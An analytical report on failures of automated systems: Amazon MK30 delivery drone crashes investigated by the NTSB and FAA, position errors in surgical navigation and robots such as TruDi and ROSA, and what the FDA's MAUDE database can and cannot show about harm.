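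An independent investigation can still lack depth. The *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on an MK30 drone that crashed at Amazon's test site in Pendleton, Oregon, on 21 February 2025 is five pages long. The investigators did not travel to the scene, and the account of the flight comes from Amazon. By contrast, the NTSB held a two-day hearing on the crash of the cargo aircraft UPS flight 2976 before writing its final report (closing remarks in NTSB, 2026).

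Amazon was testing the emergency landing of its MK30 delivery drone. Staff had placed a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone overhead. The MK30 detected that drone, descended, struck the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as a failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. The report does not state whether the software had detected the cart, so it doesn't explain why the drone hit it. It lists the pilot's certificates, flying hours and last medical examination, which suit a crewed aircraft better than one that flies itself, but it gives no software version.

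### Pendleton: motors off in the air

Two MK30 drones had crashed at the same site two months earlier, according to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal. Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December 2024, one dropped a parcel at a dummy house and flew back to land, but cut power to all six propellers while it was still 66 metres up. Four minutes later, the other did the same at 56 metres. Neither crash injured anyone. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes 3.7 seconds and ends at about 130 km/h, so a remote pilot has almost no chance to respond.

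According to the article, a software update had made the drones' lidar more prone to errors in rain. The lidar gave incorrect height readings, and the software mistakenly detected a landing and therefore shut off the motors.

RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record for one of the two drones, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. This confirms the software change, the wrong altitude and the loss of power, so the altitude error is graded "found by an independent investigation".

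Lidar and a false landing probably both played a part in the crashes, although neither appears in the NTSB's probable cause. Bloomberg took both details from other NTSB documents. Amazon's spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said the company now used several sensor inputs so that a faulty lidar reading could not cause an accident. She would have had little reason to say this if lidar had played no part. A false landing would also explain why two drones shut down their motors in mid-air within minutes of each other.

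#### The disputed rain

Rain is the least well-supported part of the published sequence of events. The Bloomberg article says the drones flew through light rain and cites the NTSB as saying that the sensors were vulnerable to rain. But the aviation magazine FLYING reported that, according to the agency's final report, there was no rain in the area that day (FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*).

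Both accounts could be based on NTSB documents. Short NTSB reports may take their weather data from a nearby station rather than the crash site. For the February crash, the station was one nautical mile away and took its reading 20 minutes after the accident. That reading could have missed a light shower, and Bloomberg may have seen a weather description from someone at the site. The record's entry for visual flying conditions does not rule out light rain, because those conditions depend on visibility and cloud. Rain is a reported cause, but confirming it would require the agency's full file.

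Later accounts mostly omit this uncertainty. DroneXL states as fact that the sensors mistook rain for the ground. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database whose text is labelled as AI-generated, does the same and adds that the removal of back-up sensors contributed. Someone using such a database to count rain-related robot accidents would include Pendleton without learning that the final report is said to contradict the claim.

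Airborne particles may still be a problem for the MK30. Amazon paused its commercial drone flights in January 2025 to change the software and told GeekWire that the Pendleton crash was not the primary reason. It cited a concern that dust around its Phoenix-area site could produce inaccurate altitude data in "extremely rare cases". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the changes, including adjustments to altitude sensing, on 12 March.

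#### The missing landing switches

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's three unnamed sources said that the software confirmed a landing only when at least two of three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. The MK30 has no such switches.

If that description is right, the older arrangement would have blocked this error. At 66 metres the lidar would have indicated a landing, but both switches would still have been extended, so the vote would have gone two to one against shutting down. The switches also worked by physical contact, so they would not have shared an optical sensor's weakness in rain or dust.

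Amazon called the reporting misleading. Kudrna said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said that Amazon had found other ways to replicate the switches' function, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design. She declined to describe how the altitude-sensing systems worked.

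Her objection is partly reasonable, because nobody has tested an MK30 with switches under the same conditions, and switches can jam or break. But she doesn't explain why the replacement failed twice in four minutes. The removal of the switches is well supported, since Amazon disputed its significance but not that it happened. The claim that the removal allowed the crashes depends on the unnamed sources and the voting logic they described, and the NTSB did not include it in the probable cause.

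### Tolleson: a crane that went up after the scan

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones on commercial flights hit the same mobile crane about nine minutes apart. The crane reached the site at 5.30 a.m., and workers erected it between 7.30 and 8.00. Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the surrounding rooftops twice a day. That morning they had scanned at about 6.58, before the crane went up, and the next scan was due around midday. The crane was still unmapped when the first drone hit it at 9.49.

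According to its flight data, the drone flew steadily east at about 61 metres, the planned height, until recording stopped about 46 metres short of the crane. At the MK30's top cruising speed, it would have covered that distance in 1.4 seconds. A drone that had detected the crane early enough should already have been turning or climbing, so the software probably either missed the crane or detected it too late. The software may also have detected the crane but the planner did not respond. The published record does not include the software's list of objects, which would distinguish between these explanations.

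The reported heights also don't quite agree. The crane's operator put the top of the crane at about 60 metres and the impacts at 46 to 50 metres, well below the drone's last recorded height. The operator may have misjudged the height of the impacts when looking up from the ground, or the drone may have descended in the final second.

The other drone left the delivery centre at 9.56, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended. According to its file on NTSB Reports, it descended from about 61 metres to 18 metres in four seconds before losing contact. FLYING noted that the descent might have come before or after the impact. The last position was about 49 metres beyond the crane, which suggests that at least the end of the descent was a fall after the collision. The file doesn't record when Amazon's staff learned of the first crash, so it is unclear whether they could have kept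 the second drone on the ground.

Both batteries caught fire. BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026) reported that official records list no injuries, although one person was checked for smoke inhalation. Amazon said it would resume flights two days after the crashes, Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reported. It later said an internal review had left it confident there was no issue with the drones or their technology, and that it had added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes (CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*).

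That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that the MK30 has a "best-in-class" system for detecting and avoiding obstacles. Both can be true if Amazon never designed the system to detect a crane at cruising speed. In that case the drones worked as intended, but the morning scan was the only protection against a new obstacle on the route. The NTSB files are labeled "Factual report" and give no probable cause, so the conclusion of Amazon's review is still only the company's own account.

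### Cables and an apartment building

There is less official evidence about the later collisions. On 18 November 2025 an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a delivery, then made an emergency landing. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB classed the collision as a "non-action event" and did not investigate. Neither FLYING's account nor Amazon's published remarks show whether the cable was on the drone's map or whether its sensors detected it.

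In February 2026 another MK30 struck an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Amazon said the drone was in vertical flight. AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* reported that a resident who filmed it said it appeared to move slowly towards the building. An apartment block is much less likely than a crane or a cable to be missing from a map. The drone could have misjudged its own position, failed to detect the wall or drifted because of a control fault. Amazon said only that it was investigating the cause. TallyAero's *N724PA* (2026), an automated listing dated 5 May, shows no NTSB record for the MK30 later than the one for Tolleson.

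On 20 November 2026 an Amazon MK30 drone hit a fibre-optic cable in Huntington Woods, Michigan, after delivering a bottle of shampoo. It lost a propeller, came down on a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines, but injured nobody. Jim Brennan, the customer, said he saw it rise into the cable. The MK30 normally climbs straight up after a delivery, according to an FAA assessment described in Richman's *Amazon Drone Delivers Shampoo, Then Crashes Onto a Neighbor’s Garage in Michigan*. If it had also come straight down at the same spot, it should have hit the cable then. It may have moved sideways near the ground, and an investigator would want to know whether its sensors covered the space above it.

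Michael Healander runs Airspace Link, a company that coordinates drone traffic, including Amazon's. He said that some low-altitude locations "aren't mapped well enough" and suggested more detection on the aircraft (Javed, in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*). This is informed opinion, not a finding about the crash. The FAA's preliminary notice lists what the drone hit but does not explain why. The NTSB had not decided whether to investigate when Mint published *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* describes both agencies as investigating.

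| Crash | Unmapped, undetected or detected too late? | Official status |
|---|---|---|
| Pendleton, December 2024 | No obstacle involved: wrong altitude | NTSB final, with a probable cause |
| Pendleton, February 2025 | Test cart: detection unknown | NTSB final, with a probable cause |
| Tolleson, October 2025 | Crane: unmapped, and either undetected, detected too late or ignored | NTSB factual report, no probable cause |
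| Waco, November 2025 | Cable: unknown | FAA inquiry, no NTSB investigation |
| Richardson, February 2026 | Building: unknown | No NTSB record listed by May 2026 |
| Huntington Woods, November 2026 | Cable: unknown | FAA preliminary notice, NTSB role unclear |

### Safeguards for a false landing and a missed obstacle

The error at Pendleton was in the drones' estimates of their own height. An aircraft can measure height in several ways, so engineers can guard against this error by comparing independent sensors. They can also use the drone's recent history. An aircraft that was 66 metres up a moment ago cannot be on the ground now, so software could keep the motors running until the measured height had fallen at a plausible rate.

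A very strict check for landing is also risky, because a drone that fails to detect that it has landed may keep its propellers turning or take off again. The drone in the February 2025 test climbed after coming to rest, but the NTSB's report does not explain why.

Height readings that agreed perfectly would not have revealed the crane at Tolleson. Avoiding such obstacles requires up-to-date maps, sensors with enough forward range, or a route away from the places where obstacles appear. A drone flying at 117 km/h must detect an obstacle about 163 metres away to have five seconds of warning. Near a house the drone moves more slowly, but a thin cable may be only a few metres away. More frequent inspections would put new cranes on the map sooner, but they may do little about a cable that the crews have never recorded.

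Flying higher helps only if the added height is enough to clear obstacles, and the Tolleson crane could extend to about 92 metres. DroneXL reports that Zipline, a competitor, keeps its newer drone at about that height during delivery and lowers the parcel on a tether. This keeps the aircraft itself away from garden cables, whether or not its sensors can detect them.

Drones that share software or a route can make the same mistake, so an operator that unexpectedly loses one should keep the others on the ground until it knows why. This precaution would apply to both errors. At Tolleson, it would have required someone to recognise the loss and stop departures within about seven minutes.

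## Surgical guidance that shows the wrong place

The software on the Pendleton drones had the wrong altitude for the aircraft. Surgical navigation can make a similar error on a much smaller scale, showing the tip of an instrument a few millimetres from where it really is. Surgeons rely on navigation most where they can't see the tip or what surrounds it, as in the deep sinuses, the brain and the spine.

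### From scan to movement

One example is surgery on the sphenoid sinus, an air-filled space behind the nose, near the centre of the head. The carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain, run along its side walls behind a thin layer of bone. Before the operation, a CT scanner takes X-ray slices of the head, and software stacks them into a three-dimensional image.

The surgeon then has to register the scan. In the simplest method, they touch several reference points on the patient with a tracked pointer and identify the same points on the scan. Software searches for the shift and rotation that bring the two sets of points as close together as possible, then applies them to the whole scan, including structures far from any reference point.

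After registration, the system tracks the instrument. An optical system uses a camera to track markers on the handle, because the tip is hidden inside the patient. Software calculates the tip's position from the markers and the tool's known length and shape, so the position is wrong if the instrument is bent. A magnetic system doesn't need a clear view of the instrument. A generator near the head produces a weak magnetic field, a small coil in the instrument picks it up, and software calculates the coil's position from the signal. In both systems, another tracker on the patient's head lets the software correct for head movements.

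The surgeon sees the calculated tip position on the scan and can disregard it if it looks wrong. A robot instead uses the registration directly to move its arm to the planned line, and the surgeon then passes a needle, electrode or drill through a guide at the end of the arm.

### Where the error enters

Skin is a poor reference because it slides over bone. A surgeon may touch the corner of the eye 2 mm from the spot marked on the scan, and swelling can push several reference points out in the same direction.

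Registration also treats the patient as a rigid object. This works well for the skull but less well for the brain, which can sink once the surgeon opens the skull and fluid drains away. A tumour may then lie several millimetres from its position on the scan even though the skull is still aligned.

If a knock rotates the tracker attached to the patient by 1° and the target is 150 mm away, the displayed position shifts by about 2.6 mm. The software gives no warning because it can't distinguish a tracker that has slipped from a head that has turned.

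Metal can distort the field in a magnetic guidance system. The size of the error depends on where the metal and the coil are, so the display may be accurate at the nostril and wrong near the back of the sinus.

Software that outlines structures on the scan, such as an artery or the wall of a sinus, can draw them in the wrong place. This can happen even when the system shows the position of the instrument's tip correctly. A surgeon who keeps the tip clear of the outlined artery may then still hit the real one.

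Surgeons can catch many of these errors by touching a landmark they recognise and checking that the screen shows the same spot. The check is most informative close to the landmark, because the displacement caused by a rotation error grows with distance. A display that is correct at the bridge of the nose may be wrong 70 mm further in.

### Calculating the error at the target

Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer derived a formula for how errors at the reference points carry over to the place where the surgeon is working:

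TRE² ≈ (FLE²/N) × (1 + ⅓ × (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²))

- TRE is the target registration error, the typical distance between the target's true position and the position the system shows.
- FLE is the fiducial localisation error, the typical distance between a reference point's true position and the position the system measured for it. (Fiducial is the technical word for a reference point.)
- N is the number of reference points.
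- d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the target's distances from the three principal axes of the reference points. These are perpendicular lines through the centre of the group that follow the directions in which the points are most and least spread out.
- f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the typical distances of the reference points themselves from the same three axes.

"Typical" here means the root mean square, an average that gives extra weight to large errors.

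Suppose the surgeon uses four reference points, each with a localisation error of 1 mm. At the centre of the points, all three d values are zero, so TRE² is 1/4 mm². The error there is 0.5 mm, half the error of each point, because it is averaged over all four.

For a target that lies on one principal axis and is three times as far from the other two as the points typically are, the three ratios are 0, 9 and 9, which add up to 18. A third of that is 6, so TRE² is (1/4) × (1 + 6), or 1.75, and the error is about 1.3 mm. This is a typical value. If the errors at the points follow a normal distribution, roughly one registration in ten would place this target more than 2 mm from its true position.

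The surgeon can reduce the error by adding points or spreading them more widely. Using eight points instead of four would reduce it to about 0.9 mm, and placing four points twice as far from the axes would reduce it to about 0.8 mm. Wider spacing therefore helps more here, but sinus surgeons have limited room to spread the points. The easiest places to touch are on the face, and the sphenoid sinus is well behind them.

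### Why a good fit can mislead

After registration, many systems show how closely the two sets of points match. This number measures the fit only at the points the software used for registration, so it doesn't measure how accurate the guidance is elsewhere.

Four points give the software twelve measured coordinates. It adjusts six quantities to make them match, three for the shift and three for the rotation, so the alignment partly fits the measurement error. The average squared misfit that remains is about (1 − 2/N) × FLE², where N is the number of points and FLE is the localisation error. For four points with a 1 mm localisation error, the typical misfit is about 0.7 mm.

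With only three points, the fit error falls to about 0.6 mm, but the error at the centre of the points rises from 0.5 mm to about 0.6 mm because there are fewer measurements to average. A surgeon who deletes the worst-fitting point to reduce the fit error on the screen may therefore make the guidance less accurate.

Shared errors are even harder to detect. If swelling moves every reference point 3 mm in the same direction, the two sets of points can match perfectly while the whole scan is 3 mm off. The formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes errors are random and independent. It also leaves out brain shift, a tracker that moves after registration, and magnetic distortion at the instrument, so the true error at the target can be much larger than the calculated error.

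### TruDi: reports, injuries and two lawsuits

Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the TruDi sinus-surgery system, which had been on the market for about three years. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. The later reports described injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. All of these reports are unconfirmed.

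In most of the injury cases, TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. In one case, the fluid that surrounds the brain reportedly leaked from the patient's nose. In another, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both filed lawsuits in Texas.

In June 2022, the surgeon Marc Dean was inflating a small balloon to widen a sinus opening in Erin Ralph. Ralph alleges in her lawsuit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot. She spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Dean also operated on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Fernihough alleges in her lawsuit that a carotid artery "blew" during surgery and that she had a stroke the same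 day.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and the alleged injuries. It said the reports showed only that TruDi was in use during an operation in which something went wrong.

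Integra is right about the limits of what the reports can establish. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail, can't be used alone to place blame and sometimes describe the same incident more than once. But the lack of proof in these reports is not evidence that the system was accurate, and Integra's statement includes no measurements of TruDi's error in the operations concerned.

#### The before-and-after count

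Reports about TruDi rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year (eight in about three years) to 25 or more a year (at least 100 in about four years). The number of operations is missing. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would have stayed the same. New products often gain users in their first years, so some growth in use is likely, but a ninefold increase would be a lot.

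Staff may also have become more willing to report problems, particularly after the strokes and lawsuits. The share of reports that involved an injury changed little, from one in eight to about one in ten. More use or more reporting could produce this pattern, but so could a fault that increased minor and serious errors by a similar proportion. The number of reports is a good reason to investigate TruDi, but estimating the added risk would require the number of operations in each period and a check for duplicate reports.

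#### What the learned software does

In a LinkedIn post described by Reuters, Acclarent said that the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates "the shortest, valid path between two points specified by the physician". By this description, the learned software interprets the scan and suggests a route through it, which is different from tracking the instrument or registering the scan.

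In most of the injury cases, the system is said to have shown the instrument in the wrong place. A registration or tracking fault would fit that complaint better than a mistake in labelling anatomy. If the learned software had drawn an artery in the wrong place, the surgeon would have seen a correctly placed instrument beside a misleading outline of the artery. But a distressed surgeon, or a hospital employee writing a short report, might still describe this as the system showing the wrong place.

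The 2021 update could also have contributed in other ways. A release that adds machine learning can also change ordinary code, including the code for registration or display. The machine-learning software's output might also feed into the guidance the surgeon sees during the operation, since Acclarent says the technology is meant to provide real-time feedback.

An investigator could use the data from one operation to tell these explanations apart. The saved scan would show whether the software had labelled the artery correctly. The registration and tracking records would help show whether the displayed tip was in the right place, especially if the surgeon had touched a known landmark. Running the same data through the pre-2021 version of the software would show whether the update had changed the output.

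Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent set "as a goal only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology. Even if this is true, the percentage can't be converted into millimetres without knowing what Acclarent was measuring. An 80% score for labelling parts of a scan and an 80% chance of showing the tip within 2 mm would have very different consequences for a patient.

#### The courts and the regulator

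The courts have so far ruled on access to evidence. Before suing, Ralph asked a Texas court to make Acclarent answer questions under oath and hand over documents so she could find out whether the cause was the surgeon's negligence, a mistake by the specialist monitoring her nerves during the operation, or a defect in the device. The trial court agreed, but an appeals court told it to reverse the order on 7 June 2024. Walker (2024) wrote for the court in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden. The ruling does not decide whether TruDi was defective.

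According to the opinion, Ralph's lawyer told the trial court that Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". This would fit either a display that showed the wrong place or a correct display that the surgeon misread, so the stored navigation data matter more than his recollection. The lawyer also said that a representative of the monitoring company had testified that everything seemed to be working properly, but a monitoring system could work normally and still reveal nothing about the position of the instrument.

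Dean received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi, according to federal payments data that Reuters examined. That could make him reluctant to criticise the product, but the risk that a patient might blame his technique could make him more willing to fault it. Fernihough alleges in the suit that Dean warned Acclarent about unresolved issues before it added AI, but Reuters could not establish whether he did. Dean was the surgeon in both stroke cases, so they are harder to treat as independent evidence about the software.

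Both suits were still in progress in February 2026. Law360's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reported that month that a federal judge in Fort Worth had urged the parties in a case about AI-guided surgery tools to resolve a dispute over evidence themselves. The case is probably Fernihough's, which is in the same court and makes similar claims. If the navigation data exist, such a dispute could determine whether an outside expert gets to examine them.

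Regulatory action is less clear. According to Walker, Ralph's lawyer mentioned a recall to the trial court but said it was voluntary and came with little explanation. The word "voluntary" gives little indication of how serious a fault is, since companies start even some of the most serious recalls themselves. The FDA has not publicly found that TruDi's machine learning caused an injury. That doesn't rule out that it did, because the FDA's parent department told Reuters that the agency doesn't discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters. For both strokes, the strength of attribution is "alleged by a claimant".

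### ROSA Brain: an arm on the wrong line

The evidence of a positioning fault is much firmer for ROSA Brain, a robot that helps neurosurgeons place instruments in the head. The surgeon plans a straight path on the scan, the robot's arm moves a guide onto that line, and the surgeon passes a biopsy needle or an electrode through the guide. The target may be several centimetres inside the brain, where the surgeon can't see it.

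On 10 September 2019, Zimmer Biomet, which sells the robot, began a recall because version 3.0 of the software could drive the arm to an incorrect position. The FDA (2019) put the recall in Class I, the most serious category, which means that using the device may cause serious injury or death. The company had received five complaints, including one about a patient injury but none about a death. The recall affected 86 robots in the United States. RecallCheck's *Rosa Brain 3.0, Model No. ROSA 3.0*, a copy of the FDA's recall record, gives a total of 93, which suggests that seven were abroad.

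Zimmer Biomet (2019) described the fault as a rare anomaly in one particular sequence of steps. When it occurred, the line of the instrument did not match the mark that staff had first made on the patient's head. That mark stays on the skin whatever the software does later, so a surgeon could see before cutting that the arm was pointing somewhere else.

The company said that users had detected the problem in all cases, by eye or through software prompts, and that no patient had suffered long-term effects. This is compatible with the FDA's report of one injury if the patient recovered. But the company could count only the cases it knew about. An error that nobody noticed during surgery might have appeared later as a failed biopsy or a badly placed electrode, and hospital staff might have had no obvious reason to complain about the robot.

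Zimmer Biomet told customers to follow a workaround until its engineers could install version 3.1. Two years later, that version had its own wrong-trajectory fault. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall ROSA One 3.1 Brain application* (2021) lists the steps that trigger it. The robot shuts down after the surgeon has registered the patient. Someone restarts it, then releases the pedal and interrupts the arm's movement. If the user then picks, from three choices on the screen, the one to clear the arm out of the way, the software prompts the user for a calibration with no instrument attached. If the user completes it and presses start, the arm follows an incorrect trajectory.

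The FDA record lists the result as an "incorrect instrument configuration". The robot seems to have used incorrect data about the tool on its arm. The arm would still have gone to the wrong place even if the patient's registration had been accurate to a fraction of a millimetre, so neither a good fit nor a low target registration error would have protected the patient.

The company had received three complaints worldwide, and the fault had led a surgeon to place an electrode inaccurately. Until an update was ready, users had to press "undo" if the empty calibration window appeared, and the company sent a laminated warning label to attach to the robot. It expected to finish the updates by May 2022, about eight months after the first letters. The label is a weak safeguard because the surgical team would need it just after the robot had shut down during an operation.

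| Start of action | Software | Fault | Robots affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | ROSA Brain 3.0 | Communication errors between the robot's software and the arm's controller | 18 | Version 3.0.0.20 |
| September 2019 | ROSA Brain 3.0, including 3.0.0.20 | Arm driven to an incorrect position | 93 | Version 3.1 |
| September 2021 | ROSA One 3.1 Brain | Wrong trajectory after a shutdown and an empty calibration | 174 | A further software update |

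The 2016 entry comes from FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ComputerAssisted Surgical Device* (2017), which does not link the communication errors to a wrong arm position. But the version that corrected those errors was among those recalled in 2019. Another record copied by RecallCheck covers 16 early robots, including all 14 whose serial numbers appear in the 2016 record, and gives the reason as "Robot arm being sent to the wrong position".

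The serial numbers also suggest that many hospitals had the same robots recalled in both of the later recalls. The 2019 list includes robots BR16004, BR16005 and BR16006, and the 2021 list includes BS16904, BS16905 and BS16906. Dozens of others follow the same pattern, as though the company had renumbered each robot when upgrading it. An update can remove one positioning fault and leave or introduce another, so engineers need to repeat the position tests after each new version. Those tests should include shutdowns, cancelled movements and unusual menu choices, because testing only a procedure that ran smoothly would not have exposed the 2021 fault.

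The FDA lists the 2021 cause as "software design". The company identified both faults itself, but it had little to gain from inventing them. Anyone with a robot and the list of steps could try to reproduce the later fault. Nothing comparable is public for TruDi. The causes of the ROSA faults are graded "stated by the operator", with support from the FDA's 2021 classification. The harm to individual patients is less well documented, because neither recall notice describes it.

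### Screws in the spine

Robots for spine surgery use the same principle. The arm holds a guide on a planned line, and the surgeon drills a hole and inserts a screw to hold the vertebrae together. The screw usually passes through a pedicle, a narrow bridge of bone that joins the back of a vertebra to its solid front part. The spinal canal lies on one side of the pedicle, and nerves run just above and below it.

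A 6 mm screw in a pedicle 8 mm wide leaves 1 mm of bone on each side. The 1.3 mm error in the earlier example would push the screw through the wall if it were sideways. If the guide's angle is also off by 2°, the screw moves a further 1 mm sideways over 30 mm of depth.

Vertebrae also move separately. A tracker on one vertebra can locate that bone accurately while its neighbour has shifted since the scan, especially if the patient lay on their back for the scan and on their front for the operation. Registering each vertebra separately reduces this error but takes longer.

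The drill can also slip when it first touches sloping bone. The robot's arm may still be exactly where the plan requires, so a display based on the arm's position would show the intended line while the drill bends away from it. Better registration can't correct this, because the error occurs between the guide and the bone. A tracker on the drill might also miss it if the drill bends between the tracker and the tip.

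Surgeons can check the screws with a new X-ray or CT scan before closing the wound. The new images show the screws directly and don't depend on the original registration, so they can reveal a shared error that isn't visible on the navigation display. A surgeon can then remove and replace a misplaced screw, but this won't undo a nerve injury the drill has already caused.

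## What injury databases, recalls and street observation can count

The rise in reports about TruDi is hard to interpret because calculating a rate also requires the number of operations, which is missing. Most counts of harm from medical robots have this weakness, because regulators hold long lists of bad events but no reliable total of how often surgeons used each machine. Pavement robots have the opposite problem. Starship, for example, publishes totals for its deliveries and road crossings, both in the millions, but no full list of failures.

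### How the US device database works

The FDA publishes reports about medical devices in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. The database receives several hundred thousand reports a year, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* explains that whether an event must be reported depends on who learns of it and how serious it was.

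| Who learns of it | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that harmed no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Tells the FDA within 30 days | Tells the FDA within 30 days | Tells the FDA within 30 days if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| Importer | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days | Tells only the manufacturer, under the same condition |
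| Hospital or similar facility | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | Tells the manufacturer within 10 working days, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty to report |

Manufacturers have five working days to report an event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Doctors and patients can also report voluntarily.

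Under these rules, a perception error that harms no one can easily go unrecorded. Suppose a surgeon notices that a navigation display is 4 mm out, switches it off and finishes the operation safely. The hospital doesn't have to tell anyone. If it complains to the manufacturer anyway, the company has to report the fault only if it decides that the fault would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. A display error that a surgeon catches in time can be as large as one that leads to a stroke, so the database probably misses many errors that engineers would want to study.

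The number of records also differs from the number of events. A hospital, a manufacturer and a patient can each report the same injury, and a report about several devices appears in the search results once for each device. Other records cover several events, because the FDA lets some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of malfunctions.

Many reports lack detail. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that the agency removes trade secrets and personal medical information before publication, and that fields the reporter left blank do not appear. A reader may learn that a display was inaccurate, but not the size of the error in millimetres or the software version.

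The FDA warns against using the reports to calculate rates, compare devices or track changes over time. The reports don't show how often people use each device, and they don't necessarily establish that the device caused the event. A manufacturer can file a report while denying that its device contributed to the harm.

### Fourteen years of robotic surgery reports

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), the best-known study of these reports, covers 2000 to 2013, so it describes older machines. The researchers wrote software that searched more than 2.9 million MAUDE records for the names of surgical robots and their makers, removed records with duplicate keys, and classified the free-text descriptions using dictionaries of injuries, operations and malfunctions. The software also recognised negations, so that "no injury" would not count as an injury. The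 researchers checked the results of each step by hand.

The study found 10,624 events, including 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports. In 160 cases, the reporter described an injury but classified the event as a malfunction or "other".

A death report doesn't mean that the robot killed the patient. In the 86 death reports filed up to 2012, the researchers found that reporters attributed half of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, 12% to the patient's history and 7% to mistakes by the surgical team. The other 31% had no usable explanation. Device malfunctions were much more common in injury reports, appearing in 62% of the 410 filed in the same years.

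#### Lost pictures and wrong pictures

Video or imaging problems appeared in 275 reports (2.6%). Reporters classified 18 of these as injuries and none as deaths. The problems usually interrupted the operation. The team switched to another surgical technique in 145 cases and rescheduled the procedure in 94.

This 2.6% covers lost video and blurred images, so it is not the share of events that perception errors caused. A surgeon notices these problems at once, but may not immediately notice when a clear display shows the wrong place. Most of the data came from da Vinci robots, which left most of the interpretation to the surgeon. If a surgeon misread a sharp image and cut an artery, the report would probably list a human mistake.

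One report in the study shows how hard it can be to assign an event to a single cause, because the equipment, the team's training and the surgeon's decision all contributed to a patient's injury. An electronic component failed, and the robot stopped with an unrecoverable error. The surgeon moved the camera by hand instead of switching to another technique. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that holds the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured.

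#### A jump in reports

The number of reports per 100,000 procedures averaged about 550 from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013. Reported injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 procedures from 2007 onwards, which suggests that the robots did not become nearly twice as dangerous.

Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012, mainly for broken instrument cables, and that publicity about robotic surgery in early 2013 led to more reports. Either can increase the number of reports even if the machines stay the same.

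### Newer figures for the da Vinci

*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) covers January 2015 to June 2025 in the same database. The rates for the earlier study in this table are that study's totals divided by its figure of about 1,745,000 procedures.

| | Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2000–2013 | Hsieh and Huang, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10,624 | 66,651 |
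| Procedures | About 1.7 million | About 15.9 million |
| Reports per 100,000 procedures | 609 | 420 |
| Injuries per 100,000 | 80 | 55 |
| Deaths per 100,000 | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| Switches to another technique per 100,000 | 45 | 22 |

Every rate is lower in the newer study. Robotic surgery may well have become safer, but the two studies may also have counted different sets of procedures. The earlier study used US operations, while the newer one's average of about 1.5 million a year looks more like a worldwide total. If most of the reports still came from US hospitals, dividing them by worldwide operations would understate the rate.

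In the newer study, injuries were reported about 30 times as often per procedure for the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, as for the more common X and Xi models. Deaths were reported about six times as often. Differences this large deserve investigation, but surgeons may use the SP for different operations or report its problems more readily. More thorough reporting could explain why the ratio is much higher for injuries than for deaths, since a minor injury is more likely than a death to go unreported.

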